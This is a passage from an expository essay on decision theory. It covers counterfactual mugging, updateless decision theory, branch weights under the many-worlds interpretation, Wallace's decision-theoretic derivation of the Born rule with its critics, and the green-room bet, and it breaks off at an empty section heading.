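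One philosopher who has written about acting on commitments one never made does not think violating Guaranteed Payoffs is a decisive objection. He would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker even once he was safe in the city. He points out that deterrence has the same structure. A country may avoid invasion because its enemies predict that it would destroy everything in response. If they invade anyway, carrying out the threat gains nothing, although a policy of carrying it out may have been the best one to adopt. Much of the dispute over whether to call such acts rational seems merely verbal to him.

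He worries more about which state of ignorance the agent should judge its policy from. To pay in a logical mugging, it has to set aside what it knows about the digit but remember the rules of Omega's game. In Nesov's puzzle it learned the rules and the result together, so it has to imagine a state of knowledge that nobody has ever been in. If it can do that, it is unclear how far back it should go. As a child it may have believed in a religion it now rejects, and it would not want to be bound by a policy chosen then. If it went back further, it might forget logic as well, and he jokes that it could end up making offerings to impossible gods. An agent willing to accept a guaranteed loss of money also gives up a simple check on whether its reasoning has gone wrong.

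The doubt is serious for ordinary and logical coins, though stipulating that the coin is fair partly answers it by supplying the weight of one half. It is a weaker objection to paying after a quantum coin. The quantum state just before the measurement is a real state of the world and determines each branch's weight, so an agent does not have to invent a point of view to find the weights. Drescher's remark about amplitude is therefore stronger than it first appears. With a quantum coin, the winner is real and the weights have a physical basis, though the agent still needs a reason to care about the branch it is not in.

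### Advice that depends on an interpretation

In *Quantum versus logical bombs* (2013), Stuart Armstrong describes a doomsday machine that will kill everyone unless the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is zero. For €5, someone can replace this trigger with a quantum one that spares a tenth of the branches by weight. If squared amplitude works exactly like probability, both triggers give a 10 per cent chance of survival, and there is no reason to spend the money. But if Everett was right, the quantum trigger guarantees that humanity survives in some branch, while the logical trigger will most likely kill everyone in every branch.

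Armstrong expects most people to prefer the quantum trigger. Utilitarians who think a universe with a tenth of the weight is worth exactly a tenth as much should be indifferent, and would accept €5 to switch back to the logical trigger. He then asks how small a share of the branches, by weight, the quantum trigger could spare before those who prefer it changed their minds. They might accept one in twenty, or one in ten thousand, but they have to stop somewhere unless they are willing to ignore weight altogether.

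The stopping point depends on how quickly the value of additional survivors diminishes. Suppose the value of the future is proportional to the square root of the total weight that survives, with full survival worth 1. The logical trigger has an expected value of 0.1. A quantum trigger that spares a tenth of the weight is worth √0.1, or about 0.32, for certain. Someone with these values would prefer the quantum trigger as long as it spared more than one hundredth of the weight, since √0.01 = 0.1. She prefers a certain partial loss to a gamble with everything, as she might if humanity were spread over ten planets, and this preference does not require her to value anything unreal.

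One reader found it alarming that an ethical choice could depend on an interpretation of quantum mechanics. The reader argued that two theories that make the same predictions are the same theory described in different ways, and that nobody should act differently because they prefer one description. By this argument, the agent in the mugging can't learn from any experiment whether the heads branch exists, so its existence should not affect whether the agent pays.

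Someone replied with the example of a spaceship that carries colonists beyond the cosmological horizon, from where no signal can return. People on Earth will never learn what happened to the colonists, but they can still want them to survive. The critic answered that people saw the ship leave, which is strong evidence that the colonists exist. The critic thought nobody had comparable evidence for other branches, and likened believing in them to believing that invisible fairies carry raindrops to the ground. The other side responded that people can observe the state of the world before a measurement just as well as they can observe a launch. If the best theory of what happens next includes two branches, that observation is evidence for both. Everett's theory also adds nothing to the equations of quantum mechanics, whereas the fairies would be an addition to the physics of rain.

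The spaceship example shows that preferences can reasonably concern things nobody will ever observe. It does not show that other branches exist, but an agent can act on the possibility without being certain, as the calculation with q illustrates. The premise that the theories make identical predictions is only partly true. Other readers pointed out that in theories where the quantum state really collapses, there is a limit to how large a superposition can become, and experiments could in principle find it. Bohmian mechanics, which adds definite particle positions to the quantum state, is a better example of a rival that experiments seem unable to distinguish from Everett's theory.

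Some practical proposals already depend on the many-worlds interpretation. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute published one that involves adding randomness to decisions. Its author accepts that it would be totally useless if many-worlds were false, but is still willing to see some money lost on speculative projects like this, particularly if the possible losses are limited.

Caring about unobservable facts can also lead to very bad decisions. *Another problem with quantum measure* considers a theory on which the total measure of the universe keeps increasing. An agent that valued outcomes in proportion to total measure would eventually base all its decisions on this theory, however unlikely it seemed at first. For example, if measure doubled every day, a theory with a credence of one in a million would outweigh an alternative with constant measure after about twenty days. An agent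 can avoid this by making the weights within each theory add up to one, as the first threshold calculation did. It can then still care about other branches without giving a theory more influence just because the theory implies that more exists.

### A winner somewhere else

A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that even the logical trigger would not kill everyone, because in many branches nobody would have built the machine or its designer would have chosen a different digit. The same reasoning can apply to the mugging. If the universe is large enough, Omega may be playing elsewhere with agents just like this one, and some of their coins will have landed heads.

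Suppose Omega plays with a million such agents, using ordinary deterministic coins, and half of the coins land tails. If all the agents follow a policy of paying, those who see tails lose $50 million in total and those who see heads gain $5 billion. All of this money is real, although none of the coins was quantum. An agent that counts only real winners, and cares about these distant ones, therefore has a reason to pay.

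A reader of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* considered a related game in which Omega offers an agent that values only paperclips a choice between 10¹⁰ paperclips and 10²⁰ staples. The reader argued that the agent should choose the staples, because in about half of all such games the roles would be reversed, and an agent that valued only staples would be choosing whether to produce a much larger number of paperclips. If both kinds of agent reason alike, each gets more of what it values overall. The exchange fails if one agent wants paperclips minus staples and the other wants staples minus paperclips, because every gain for one is then an equal loss for the other. Omega's game with money does not have this problem, since everyone who plays wants more money.

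However, the argument changes the puzzle. Nesov says the deal is unique, but the argument relies on being unable to isolate one game from all the others, as the reader who proposed the paperclip exchange conceded. It also requires a different kind of concern. The agent in the heads branch of a quantum coin shares the paying agent's whole life up to the toss, while a distant duplicate only resembles the paying agent. Someone who cares about her successors because they continue her life may therefore not care about the duplicate at all.

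If every mathematical structure exists, as Tegmark proposes, it is much harder to stipulate that only one outcome of a deterministic coin flip is real. A world where the coin landed heads is then as real as the one where it landed tails, so an agent that pays only if the winner is real has to treat the deterministic coin like a quantum one, provided it gives the heads world enough weight. But even Tegmark's multiverse contains no world where the 10,000th digit of pi is odd. To ask for money when no real winner exists anywhere, Omega would have to use arithmetic instead of a coin, and use the same digit in every world where it plays.

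## Whether a plan made before branching must hold after it

Before an evenly weighted quantum toss, Alice calculates that a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950. If she updates on seeing tails and cares only about her own branch, she then refuses to pay. Both calculations are correct, but she goes against a plan she approved. One attempt to derive the Born rule relies on an axiom that seems to forbid such reversals. This raises the question of whether Alice has done anything irrational.

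### Axioms for a branching world

Deutsch argued in 1999 that a rational agent who is about to branch must weight her successors by squared amplitude. Wallace (2002), in *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited*, attributes an influential early criticism to a misunderstanding, because Deutsch had not made it clear that he was assuming the Everett interpretation. His proof looks suspect if read as a claim about a theory with collapse. Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, turned the argument into a theorem meant to show that an agent who knows that an outcome has branch weight p must act as if it had probability p.

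In Wallace's setting, an act is something like making a measurement and collecting a prize that depends on the result. It transforms the quantum state of the agent's branch, usually into several branches, and the agent's successor in each one gets a reward. Some axioms concern which acts are available. For example, the agent can split her branch in any proportions, and a successor can erase the record of how she got her reward. The other axioms constrain the agent's preferences.

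| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Ordering | The agent's preferences rank the available acts without going in circles. |
| Diachronic consistency | If no successor prefers continuation B to continuation A, the agent must not prefer B beforehand. If, in addition, at least one successor prefers A, the agent must prefer A too. |
| Branching indifference | The agent does not care whether a branch splits further, as long as everyone in it keeps the same reward. |
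| State supervenience | Preferences between acts depend only on the physical state in which the acts leave the agent's branch. |
| Macrostate indifference | The agent does not care about microscopic details that make no large-scale difference. |
| Continuity | If the agent prefers one act to another, very small changes to either act do not alter the preference. |

Branching indifference may look the least obvious of these. In *Three kinds of branching universe*, an unpublished paper that he warns he may no longer endorse, Wallace (2005) grants that someone might reasonably want as many successors as possible. He replies that this person would have to track countless microscopic events that have no detectable effect on her, and estimate how much branching each choice would cause over the whole future of the universe. He compares her to someone who claims to want a partner with a prime number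 of atoms, but whose choice will be guided by something else. In the 2009 paper, Wallace adds the usual Everettian reply to branch counting, that branches have no definite number.

Wallace defends diachronic consistency by pointing out that carrying out a decision takes time, so a person whose aims kept changing along the way could not act on any plan. People do occasionally conflict with their later selves, as when someone asks a friend not to let her order a third glass of wine. But these conflicts are exceptions, whereas an agent in an Everettian universe branches trillions of times a second. Wallace argues that agency would be impossible if branching regularly put people in conflict with their successors.

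### From the axioms to the Born rule

Suppose a quantum coin has equal weights for heads and tails. One ticket pays Alice a prize in the heads branch, and another pays the same prize in the tails branch. Wallace's argument that she must value the tickets equally goes as follows:

1. Once the bookmaker has paid out, each successor can erase all record of how the coin landed. She keeps whatever she has won, so by branching indifference she does not mind whether she erases the record.
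2. By diachronic consistency, Alice does not mind beforehand whether either ticket comes with erasure.
3. With erasure, both tickets lead to the same quantum state, in which half the weight goes to a successor with the prize and half to one without it. By state supervenience, Alice is indifferent between them.
4. By ordering, she is also indifferent between the tickets without erasure.

If heads has a weight of two thirds, a successor who wins on heads can split her branch into two of weight one third each. Neither she nor Alice minds the split, and the result is equivalent to a ticket that pays in two out of three equally weighted branches. Sebens and Carroll divide branches in a similar way to derive credences, but Wallace's argument concerns preferences and needs no uncertainty. He generalises it to show that two acts are equally good if they give each reward the same total weight, and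 that moving weight from a worse reward to a better one improves an act.

The rest of the proof assigns utilities. Suppose Alice gives a holiday a utility of 1 and no prize a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between a book for certain and a quantum gamble with a weight of 0.3 on the holiday, the book has a utility of 0.3. Now consider an act that gives weights of 0.5 to the holiday, 0.2 to the book and 0.3 to no prize. A successor with the book would not mind exchanging it for the gamble, so by diachronic consistency Alice does not mind either. The exchange raises the total weight of the holiday to

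0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.56

which is also the expected utility of the original act when one uses branch weights as probabilities.

Greaves objected to an earlier version of the proof because it assumed Measurement Neutrality. In the 2009 version, Wallace derives this principle from the other axioms. Someone who shares Greaves's doubt, and thinks an agent may care about the pattern of branches a laboratory procedure creates, should now object to branching indifference instead.

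*Has the Born rule been proven?* (Finkelstein 2009), a "somewhat-lighthearted" reply to Wallace, describes a character called the Stoic, who is supposed to satisfy every axiom and still ignore the Born rule. The Stoic always expects to end up in the branch with the largest reward. He also believes that, whatever he chooses, all the money in the universe will tunnel into his pocket in some branch of tiny weight. He is therefore indifferent between all acts, and the theorem holds for him only trivially, because every act has the same utility. The theorem can tie an agent's choices to branch weights only if the agent prefers some acts to others.

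### An idle measurement

Wallace uses the axioms to argue against counting branches. Suppose Alice measures a particle's spin and receives a reward worth r if the result is "up". An agent who gives the two branches equal weight values this arrangement at r/2. Now suppose the successor with the reward makes another two-outcome measurement that affects nobody's reward. Two of the three branches then contain the reward, so the agent's valuation rises to 2r/3.

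With a reward of $600, the idle measurement raises the value from $300 to $400. Alice would want her successor to make it even if it cost $10, because two successors with $590 and one with nothing average about $393. But the successor already has her $600 and would see no reason to spend $10. By branching indifference, the successor does not care about the measurement even if it is free, and diachronic consistency then requires Alice not to care either. Branch counting therefore cannot satisfy both axioms.

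Someone who simply wants as many rewarded successors as possible can avoid the conflict, because the successor with $600 would also want to split. But she has to reject branching indifference and explain how she can act on the number of successors when physics does not define that number.

### Whether refusing Omega breaks the axiom

Diachronic consistency seems to apply directly to the mugging, since Alice approves a policy of paying and her tails successor rejects it. But both successors have something at stake:

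| Policy | Tails successor | Heads successor |
|---|---|---|
| Pay after tails | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Refuse after tails | $0 | $0 |

The tails successor prefers refusing, and the heads successor prefers that the tails successor pay. The axiom restricts Alice's preference only if no successor disagrees, so here it allows her to prefer either policy.

Suppose instead that Omega has already predicted payment, and that the heads successor will get $10,000 whatever the tails successor does. Only the tails successor now has anything to lose, so the axiom requires Alice to prefer that the tails successor refuse. Alice can accept this, because refusing would save $100 at no cost to anyone. When she approved the policy of paying, she was comparing Omega predicting payment with Omega predicting refusal. Diachronic consistency applies only to comparisons between continuations that follow the same initial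 act, and Omega's prediction comes before those continuations.

The theorem also assumes that a successor's acts affect only her own branch. Wallace says in a footnote that a copy's actions cannot be causally relevant to the original in an Everettian universe. Omega obeys this rule, because it can make its prediction before the toss and send nothing between branches. Yet the heads successor's reward still depends on what the tails successor would do. Acts as Wallace defines them cannot represent that dependence, so the theorem does not cover the mugging. An updating Alice can follow the Born rule in every case the theorem covers and still refuse Omega.

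If we apply the axioms anyway, the agent that pays violates one of them. Suppose the tails successor erases every trace of Omega's game after making her choice. If she pays, her branch ends up in the same state as if there had been no game and she had thrown away $100. An updateless agent pays Omega but would not throw away $100, so it violates state supervenience. It can reply that the axiom is plausible only where nothing in another branch depends on the choice.

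Wallace's reason for adopting diachronic consistency still counts somewhat against an updating Alice. He rejects Albert's joking proposal to multiply branch weights by body mass because an agent who followed it would want successors with good results to gain weight, and might hire "minders" to make them eat. An updating Alice who knew about Omega's game would also want a minder, to make her tails successor pay. However, Wallace accepts that isolated conflicts can be rational. He thinks making a single copy of oneself and forcing it to do a dangerous job may be callous but is not irrational. He objects to conflicts that arise whenever people branch, and predictors like Omega are not that common.

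The theorem can still give an updateless agent the branch weights that Dai's algorithm lacks. In ordinary cases, where nobody is predicting her choices, an updateless agent who cares about each branch separately has no special reason to reject Wallace's axioms. If she accepts them in those cases, she gets the Born weights. She can then use the same weights to compare whole policies, including policies for Omega's game, where the toss is evenly weighted and paying again has an average payoff of $4,950. Extending the weights from ordinary acts to policies is a further assumption, though a natural one.

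### An agent who wants her successors to be equal

Finkelstein also describes an Egalitarian, who wants all his successors to fare as equally as possible. If Alice is an Egalitarian, she would rather have two equally weighted successors receive $2 and $3 than $1 and $4, even though both pairs average $2.50.

This preference alone does not conflict with the Born rule. If the utility of money is its square root, $2 and $3 have an average utility of about 1.57, while $1 and $4 have an average of 1.5. Wallace responds similarly to Price's concern about fairness between branches, saying that an agent can assign very low utilities to bad outcomes and still maximise a weighted sum. (If she would accept no suffering in any branch, however small its weight, she violates continuity.) Finkelstein rules out this answer by stipulating that every extra dollar is worth the same to the Egalitarian, who objects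 to the inequality itself.

Finkelstein does not say how much money the Egalitarian would sacrifice for equality. Suppose Alice values an outcome at the average payment minus the gap between the richest and poorest successors. After an even split, one successor gets $1 and has no choice to make, while the other can take either $1 or $2. Alice compares the results as follows:

$1 and $2: 1.50 − 1 = 0.50

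$1 and $1: 1 − 0 = 1

Before branching, Alice wants the successor with a choice to take $1. But this successor cares only about equality among her own descendants, who will be equal either way, so she takes $2. The other successor does not mind. Alice has therefore violated diachronic consistency.

Finkelstein compares the Egalitarian to a grandparent who wants two cousins to do equally well, though neither cousin's parent cares about the other cousin. He argues that an agent who follows the Born rule also cares about something her successors do not, namely the relative weights of their branches. The comparison is not quite fair, because an agent who follows the Born rule is happy for each successor to choose what that successor thinks best, while the Egalitarian wants to overrule one of hers.

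His reply to Wallace's argument about agency is better. Even if people branch trillions of times a second, they do not make decisions that often, and occasional conflicts with their successors would not stop them from acting. Wallace's axiom, however, forbids even one. The Egalitarian may have to bind her successors or watch some of her plans fail. That is a practical disadvantage, but it does not make her irrational, just as a grandparent is not irrational for tying up money in a trust to keep the grandchildren equal.

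An updateless Egalitarian would not need to bind her successors to the plan. Dai's utility function can include the gap between branches, so the successor who could take $2 would still judge the plan by its effect on both branches and would take $1. Finkelstein's successors abandon the plan only because, after the split, they care about just their own descendants.

Wallace discusses a similar case suggested by Elga. A student prefers physics to history but would most like to study physics in one branch and history in the other. Wallace asks what would stop the history student from switching to physics after the split, since this would not hurt the one already studying physics. An updateless student would stay in history, because switching would remove the variety that made the plan attractive. Diachronic consistency assumes that one can say what each successor prefers without mentioning the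 other branches, which is not true of this student or the updateless Egalitarian.

An updateless agent with such preferences does not always pay Omega. By the Egalitarian's measure above, paying is worth 4,950 − 10,100 = −5,150 and refusing is worth 0, so the Egalitarian would plan to refuse and then do so.

### New knowledge and new aims

An agent that keeps to its plans does not have to pay to bind itself. Suppose Alice knows about Omega's game before the toss, and a lawyer offers, for $50, to make sure she pays Omega if the coin lands tails. An updating Alice should accept, which leaves her with an expected $4,900. An updateless Alice does not need the lawyer and keeps the full $4,950. If neither Alice knows about the game before the toss, the updating one cannot hire the lawyer in time and loses the whole benefit.

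People usually have good reason to abandon a plan when they learn something it did not allow for. Someone who planned a picnic without considering the weather should stay at home if there is a storm. But a policy of paying after tails already allows for tails, and before a quantum toss Alice knew that one of her successors would see tails. The successor who sees tails has learned only that she is that successor.

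Her aims may also have changed, since the heads branch is no longer in her future, and it is not obvious why the earlier aims should prevail. In Wallace's wine example, most people would side with the person who asked her friend for help, but perhaps because they think a third glass would be bad for her, not because she made the request first.

Philosophers describe someone who sticks to a plan against her present preferences as resolute. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou examines several arguments that a rational agent can be resolute. On some of these arguments, it can be rational not to reconsider a decision; on others, it can be rational to follow a beneficial way of deliberating even when it leads to an act one would rather not perform. These arguments could justify an updating Alice in sticking to the plan even though she wants to keep her $100. An updateless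 Alice still ranks the policies as she did before the toss, so she has no contrary preference to overcome.

### Schwarz's criticism

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks that how someone came to face a choice is generally irrelevant to what she should do. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he criticises functional decision theory, which was developed by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares and is closely related to Dai's theory. A functional decision theorist asks what would happen if the theory recommended a given act, and so takes into account anyone who has predicted what the theory recommends.

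In one of Schwarz's examples, a person can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and will never face a similar situation again. The blackmailer is very good, but not perfect, at predicting who will pay. Under functional decision theory, the person should refuse, because people who would refuse are less likely to receive such threats. Schwarz calls this "insane", since the threat has already arrived and the victim cannot choose to have avoided it. He admits that he cannot prove this from premises the theory's defenders would accept.

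Yudkowsky and Soares argue that agents who follow their theory do better. Schwarz replies that this depends on which agents one compares. Among people who have already received the threat, those who pay do better, but people with a reputation for refusing may receive fewer threats over their lives. The mugging has the same ambiguity. Refusing is better within the tails branch and paying is better on average across both, but the tails successor can still ask why the average should matter to her.

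Schwarz also describes a woman deciding whether to have children, which she is sure would make her miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory had recommended against having children, she would probably not exist, and she prefers a miserable life to none. The theory therefore recommends that she have children, even though she already exists and could have a better life without them. One reader objected that such a family could never have started, because its earliest member would have had no such reason to have children. Schwarz answered that his cases are possible because the connections in them are likely, not certain.

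He suggests changing what agents care about instead of how they decide. Suppose Alice and her clone are in separate cells. Each serves one year if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. A selfish Alice confesses, because this shortens her own sentence whatever the clone does. If she cares equally about both sentences, staying silent reduces the total from ten years to two when the clone is silent and leaves it at ten when the clone confesses, so she can choose silence by ordinary causal reasoning.

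This solution does not carry over to the mugging. A tails successor may care as much about the heads successor as about herself, but giving Omega $100 does not cause Omega to pay anyone in the heads branch. If she reasons only about what her act will cause, she still refuses. Schwarz accepts a similar limitation in Newcomb's problem, where his preferred agent would take both boxes, and says that such situations practically never arise. He also imagines a blackmail victim who is too proud to pay because she cares about something besides money. A tails successor who valued keeping to Alice's plan for its own sake could pay Omega for a similar reason.

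### Commitment to a past self

In a recent proposal, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, Schmied treats updateless choice as this kind of loyalty. He starts from the widely accepted point that it can be good to bind oneself in advance, for instance to refuse a blackmailer who predicts who will pay. He then proposes a general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. He thinks making this "great commitment" is good by definition, and describes keeping it as cooperating with one's past self. In a later comment, he calls the theory "basically just a different framing for updatelessness".

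If Alice makes the commitment before the toss, her tails successor should pay, even though Alice had never heard of Omega when she made it. The timing matters because Omega's prediction is about Alice as she was when Omega made it. If her tails successor first decides to honour such commitments when Omega asks for the money, that decision may come too late to affect the $10,000.

Schmied tests the idea on a version of a case by MacAskill. Omega, now long dead, has left an agent two transparent boxes, and the agent must take one. The right-hand box contains a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up. If Omega predicted that the agent would take the left-hand box even on seeing a bomb in it, Omega left that box empty. Otherwise, Omega put in a real bomb that will burn the agent to death. Omega's predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent sees the real bomb in the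 left-hand box.

Beforehand, a policy of taking the left-hand box avoids the cleaning but carries a 10⁻²⁴ chance of a horrible death. Someone who thinks burning to death is less than 10²⁴ times as bad as the cleaning should commit to this policy. She must then take the left-hand box even if she sees the bomb in it. If Omega's errors depend on quantum events, both the successor who burns, in a branch of tiny weight, and the successors who avoid the cleaning are real.

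Schmied believes people can make commitments of this kind, much as someone can get up early because she told herself to the night before. He says it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep one when her life was at stake. He also doubts that the proposal works as a final account. He thinks anyone who tries to justify these choices as correct will eventually need metaphysical claims, and he defends such claims in a series of posts called *Decision theory and metaphysics*.

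Dai objected in a comment that the proposal gives up too much. Schmied had described commitment theory as the study of how people should force their future selves to be irrational, whereas Dai hopes for an account of rationality that lets people do what is rational at all times. The proposal also leaves open how far back Alice should go in choosing a past self to be loyal to, which is a problem for any updateless agent. Schmied mentions an attempt to let updateless agents use some of what they learn later, but doubts that it works.

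The proposal has the advantage that Schwarz could accept much of it. He can agree that Alice should bind herself before the toss, and that a successor who values loyalty enough may reasonably pay. But Schmied's argument is about whether to make the commitment. If a tails successor does not care about the commitment, and nothing prevents her from keeping the $100, she would need some other reason to pay.

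## How choices in different branches are connected

After the toss, Alice's successor in the tails branch cannot send any signal to the heads branch, yet Omega's payment there depends on whether she would hand over $100. An updateless agent pays because of this dependence, so something other than a signal must connect the two branches.

### Why no signal passes

The Schrödinger equation acts on each term of a quantum state separately, so the heads term evolves the same way whatever the people in the tails term decide. Decoherence keeps the two terms from interfering.

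In 1991 the physicist Joseph Polchinski examined a nonlinear version of quantum mechanics, proposed by Steven Weinberg, in which this separation breaks down. He showed that it would let people send messages either through the correlations between distant particles or from one branch to another. *Quantum Causal Inference* (2007), a blog post, describes his apparatus for the second kind of message:

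1. Alice measures an electron's spin, notes whether it is up or down, and rejoins the electron's two possible paths.
2. If she saw "up", she does nothing. If she saw "down", she either leaves the electron alone or rotates its spin with a magnetic field.
3. The electron passes through a further field, whose effect on it is possible only in the nonlinear theory.
4. If she saw "up" in the first step, she measures the spin again. If she saw "down", she does nothing more.

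The second measurement gives "up" if the Alice who saw "down" left the electron alone, and "down" if she rotated it, so the Alice in the other branch learns what she did. A device that allows this is called an "Everett phone".

An Everett phone, which would send messages between branches, would let Omega wait for the tails successor to decide and then learn her decision in the heads branch. Her payment would cause the heads successor to get $10,000, so she would have an ordinary causal reason to pay if she cared enough about that successor. But an Everett phone would work only if quantum mechanics were nonlinear, and it appears to be linear, so Omega has to get its information in another way.

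### What both branches inherit

Suppose Omega scans Alice's brain on Monday and tosses the coin on Tuesday, so both branches contain the scan. In the heads branch, Omega uses the scan to run a model of Alice, tells the model that the coin landed tails, and sees whether it pays. In the tails branch, the real Alice hears the same words and reasons in the same way. Although neither answer causes the other, they match because both come from the state of her brain on Monday.

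*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) represents links between choices with a function F. If an agent follows the policy π₀, everyone whose choices depend on the agent's follows F(π₀). The value of π₀ is the expected utility when the agent and the others follow these policies. For an exact copy, F(π₀) is π₀. For a weak predictor, F(π₀) might be only a little more likely to pay when π₀ pays than when it doesn't.

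An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its acts cause, so its choice depends on whether it is asked before or after the scan. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong reference page, such an agent would commit to paying if asked before the scan, because the commitment would then affect the scan. After the scan it would refuse, even if it had not yet seen the coin. An agent that follows evidential decision theory treats its act as evidence about every choice correlated with it, including choices the act does not cause. It would still commit to paying after the scan, and would refuse only once it had seen tails.

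Both refusals depend on Alice being sure that she is not Omega's model. If the model has experiences like hers, she may not be able to tell which one she is. Suppose Omega runs the model only after heads, so that the model and the tails successor exist in branches of equal weight. Alice then gives each possibility a credence of one half, so paying is again worth $4,950.

She should then pay even if she isn't updateless, as long as she would still care about the heads successor if she were only the model. However, this reasoning fails if Omega predicts her choice with a method that involves no experiences.

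### When each side depends on the other

Two LessWrong contributors independently devised a variant called the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma. Omega tosses a coin, tells Alice the result, and asks her for $100 whichever way it landed. Omega gives her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| Alice's policy | Result after heads | Result after tails |
|---|---|---|
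| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only after heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only after tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

Suppose Alice sees heads and treats what she would have done after tails as fixed. Refusing saves her $100 whatever she would have done after tails, so she refuses. She would refuse after tails for the same reason, so she gets nothing either way. If the coin is quantum, both successors are real, and each is $9,900 worse off than if both had paid. One of the game's inventors concluded that an agent should evaluate whole policies instead of single acts. He also thought that the symmetry of the coin makes it natural for such an agent to pay in the ordinary mugging.

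A critic replied that Alice can pay in this game for a selfish reason. If she reasons the same way after heads and after tails, her paying now is a sign that she would have paid on the other result, which brings $10,000 to the branch she is in. In the ordinary mugging, paying brings nothing to her own branch, so she can consistently pay in this game and refuse in the ordinary one. The game's inventor accepted that it does not commit anyone to paying in the ordinary mugging.

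He suggested making the game asymmetrical by asking for $200 after tails, so that being willing to pay after heads would not automatically mean being willing to pay after tails. This change makes little difference, because even a weak connection between the choices is enough to make paying worthwhile. If paying raises the probability that the other side pays by d, then the expected gain from paying after heads is d × $10,000 − $100, which is positive once d exceeds one percentage point. After tails, the threshold is two percentage points. The critic seems to be right. A selfish agent in this game has a reason to take account of correlated choices, but that doesn't give her a reason to care about the winner in the mugging.

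### Choosing the whole policy at once

Knowing that her two successors reason alike helps Alice if they need to act alike, but it can mislead her if they need to act differently. Dai found that his original algorithm, UDT1, has this problem. In his example, Omega copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. The copies can't communicate. Each chooses A or B, and each gets $10 if their choices differ.

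The same game works with a quantum coin. Omega shows each of Alice's successors the result, and each chooses A or B. Omega predicts what the successor in the other branch chooses and pays $10 in each branch if the two choices differ. Suppose Alice runs UDT1 and sees tails. The algorithm asks what would follow from returning A on the input "tails":

- If returning A after tails implies returning A after heads, then by symmetry returning B implies returning B. Both options are worth $0, and the algorithm is indifferent.
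- If returning A after tails implies returning B after heads, both options are worth $10, and the algorithm is again indifferent.

In either case, it may as well return A. The successor who sees heads reasons the same way and also returns A, so both get nothing.

Dai's correction, UDT1.1, sets the observation aside and compares all four policies. Two of them give the same answer after heads as after tails and earn nothing. The other two, "A after heads, B after tails" and its reverse, earn $10 in each branch. Both successors break the tie by the same rule, settle on the same policy, and then look up their own part of it. In McAllister's notation, the mathematical intuition no longer takes an input X and an output Y. It takes a whole mapping f from inputs to outputs, and the agent maximises

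EU(f) = the sum, over all E, of M(f, E) × U(E)

One reader objected that UDT1 can win the game if it has the right mathematical intuition. For instance, the intuition could assign probability 1 to the successor who sees heads returning A and the one who sees tails returning B. UDT1 would then return the correct output in each branch. But this builds the solution into a subroutine that nobody has specified, whereas UDT1.1 finds it by search.

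The problem also arises when the options are not tied. *Updateless Decision Theory* describes a game in which an agent sees the result of a coin flip and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing if it would have chosen differently on the other result. If a UDT1 agent treats the other choice as independent and assigns probability p to it being $20, it expects $20p from choosing $20 and $10(1 − p) from choosing $10, so it takes $10 whenever p is below one third. Both successors might take $10, and neither could then gain by switching alone, whereas a UDT1.1 agent always takes $20.

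Dai concluded from his example that if reasoning about correlations cannot always get an agent to cooperate with itself, it may be unable to produce a fair outcome among agents who want different things.

### The green-room bet

Another well-known LessWrong case concerns copies who want the same thing and still seem to choose badly if they update. While Alice sleeps, an experimenter looks up a binary digit of pi that she does not know. If it is 1, 18 copies of her wake in green rooms and 2 in red. If it is 0, 2 wake in green rooms and 18 in red. The experimenter asks every copy in a green room whether to accept a bet that gives $1 to each copy in a green room and takes $3 from each copy in a red one. The bet goes ahead if everyone asked says yes, and they pay a penalty if their answers differ. Alice cares equally about all the copies.

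Before she goes to sleep, a policy of saying yes is worth

0.5 × (18 × $1 − 2 × $3) + 0.5 × (2 × $1 − 18 × $3) = −$20

When she wakes in a green room, she may update. Nine times as many copies see green after heads as after tails, so her credence in heads rises to 0.9:

0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = $5.60

Each copy in a green room now wants to accept a bet that Alice wanted them all to refuse. The same conflict arises for an agent that cares only about paperclips and not about its copies. If the bet creates one paperclip after heads and destroys three after tails, the agent expects an average loss of 1 paperclip before updating and an average gain of 0.6 after. The inventor of the case concluded that such agents would alter themselves to avoid updating on this kind of evidence. This made him uncomfortable, because he wanted to keep the reasoning by which he concludes that he is not a Boltzmann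 brain, a brain that particles form briefly by chance.

A reader then proposed a version of the problem without copies. Twenty people draw marbles from a bucket that contains either 18 green marbles and 2 red ones or the reverse, and those who draw green decide on the bet. The numbers are the same as before, but everyone knows who she is. Anyone who draws a green marble should surely be 90 per cent confident that the bucket is mostly green. The problem arises when she multiplies that credence by the result of the whole bet. The mostly green bucket gets extra weight because 18 people see green, but those 18 people jointly decide on only one bet.

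If each person who saw green had her own separate bet with the same payments, the plan of accepting would be worth

0.5 × 18 × $12 − 0.5 × 2 × $52 = $56

and the plan would agree with the updated calculation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested another remedy, which is to divide the responsibility for a joint decision among those who make it. Alice is responsible for an eighteenth of the result after heads and for half of it after tails, so accepting is worth 0.9 × $12/18 − 0.1 × $52/2 = −$2. She refuses, as she had planned.

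A quantum coin changes the problem for someone who cares about every branch. Forty successors exist, 20 in each branch. If those in green rooms say yes, the heads branch gains $12 and the tails branch loses $52, whichever room Alice is in. Her credence of 0.9 is about her location and does not affect either amount, so the weighted total stays at −$20 and she refuses. She calculates an expected gain of $5.60 only if she cares solely about the copies in her own branch. But with the digit of pi, seeing green seems to be evidence about which of the two totals is real, so even someone who cares about everybody who exists may accept.

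A completely selfish Alice has a different problem. Before she sleeps, she expects to lose a dollar, a twentieth of the total loss. In a green room, she is certain to gain a dollar if everyone says yes, so her credence in heads doesn't matter.

### Counting the same copies twice

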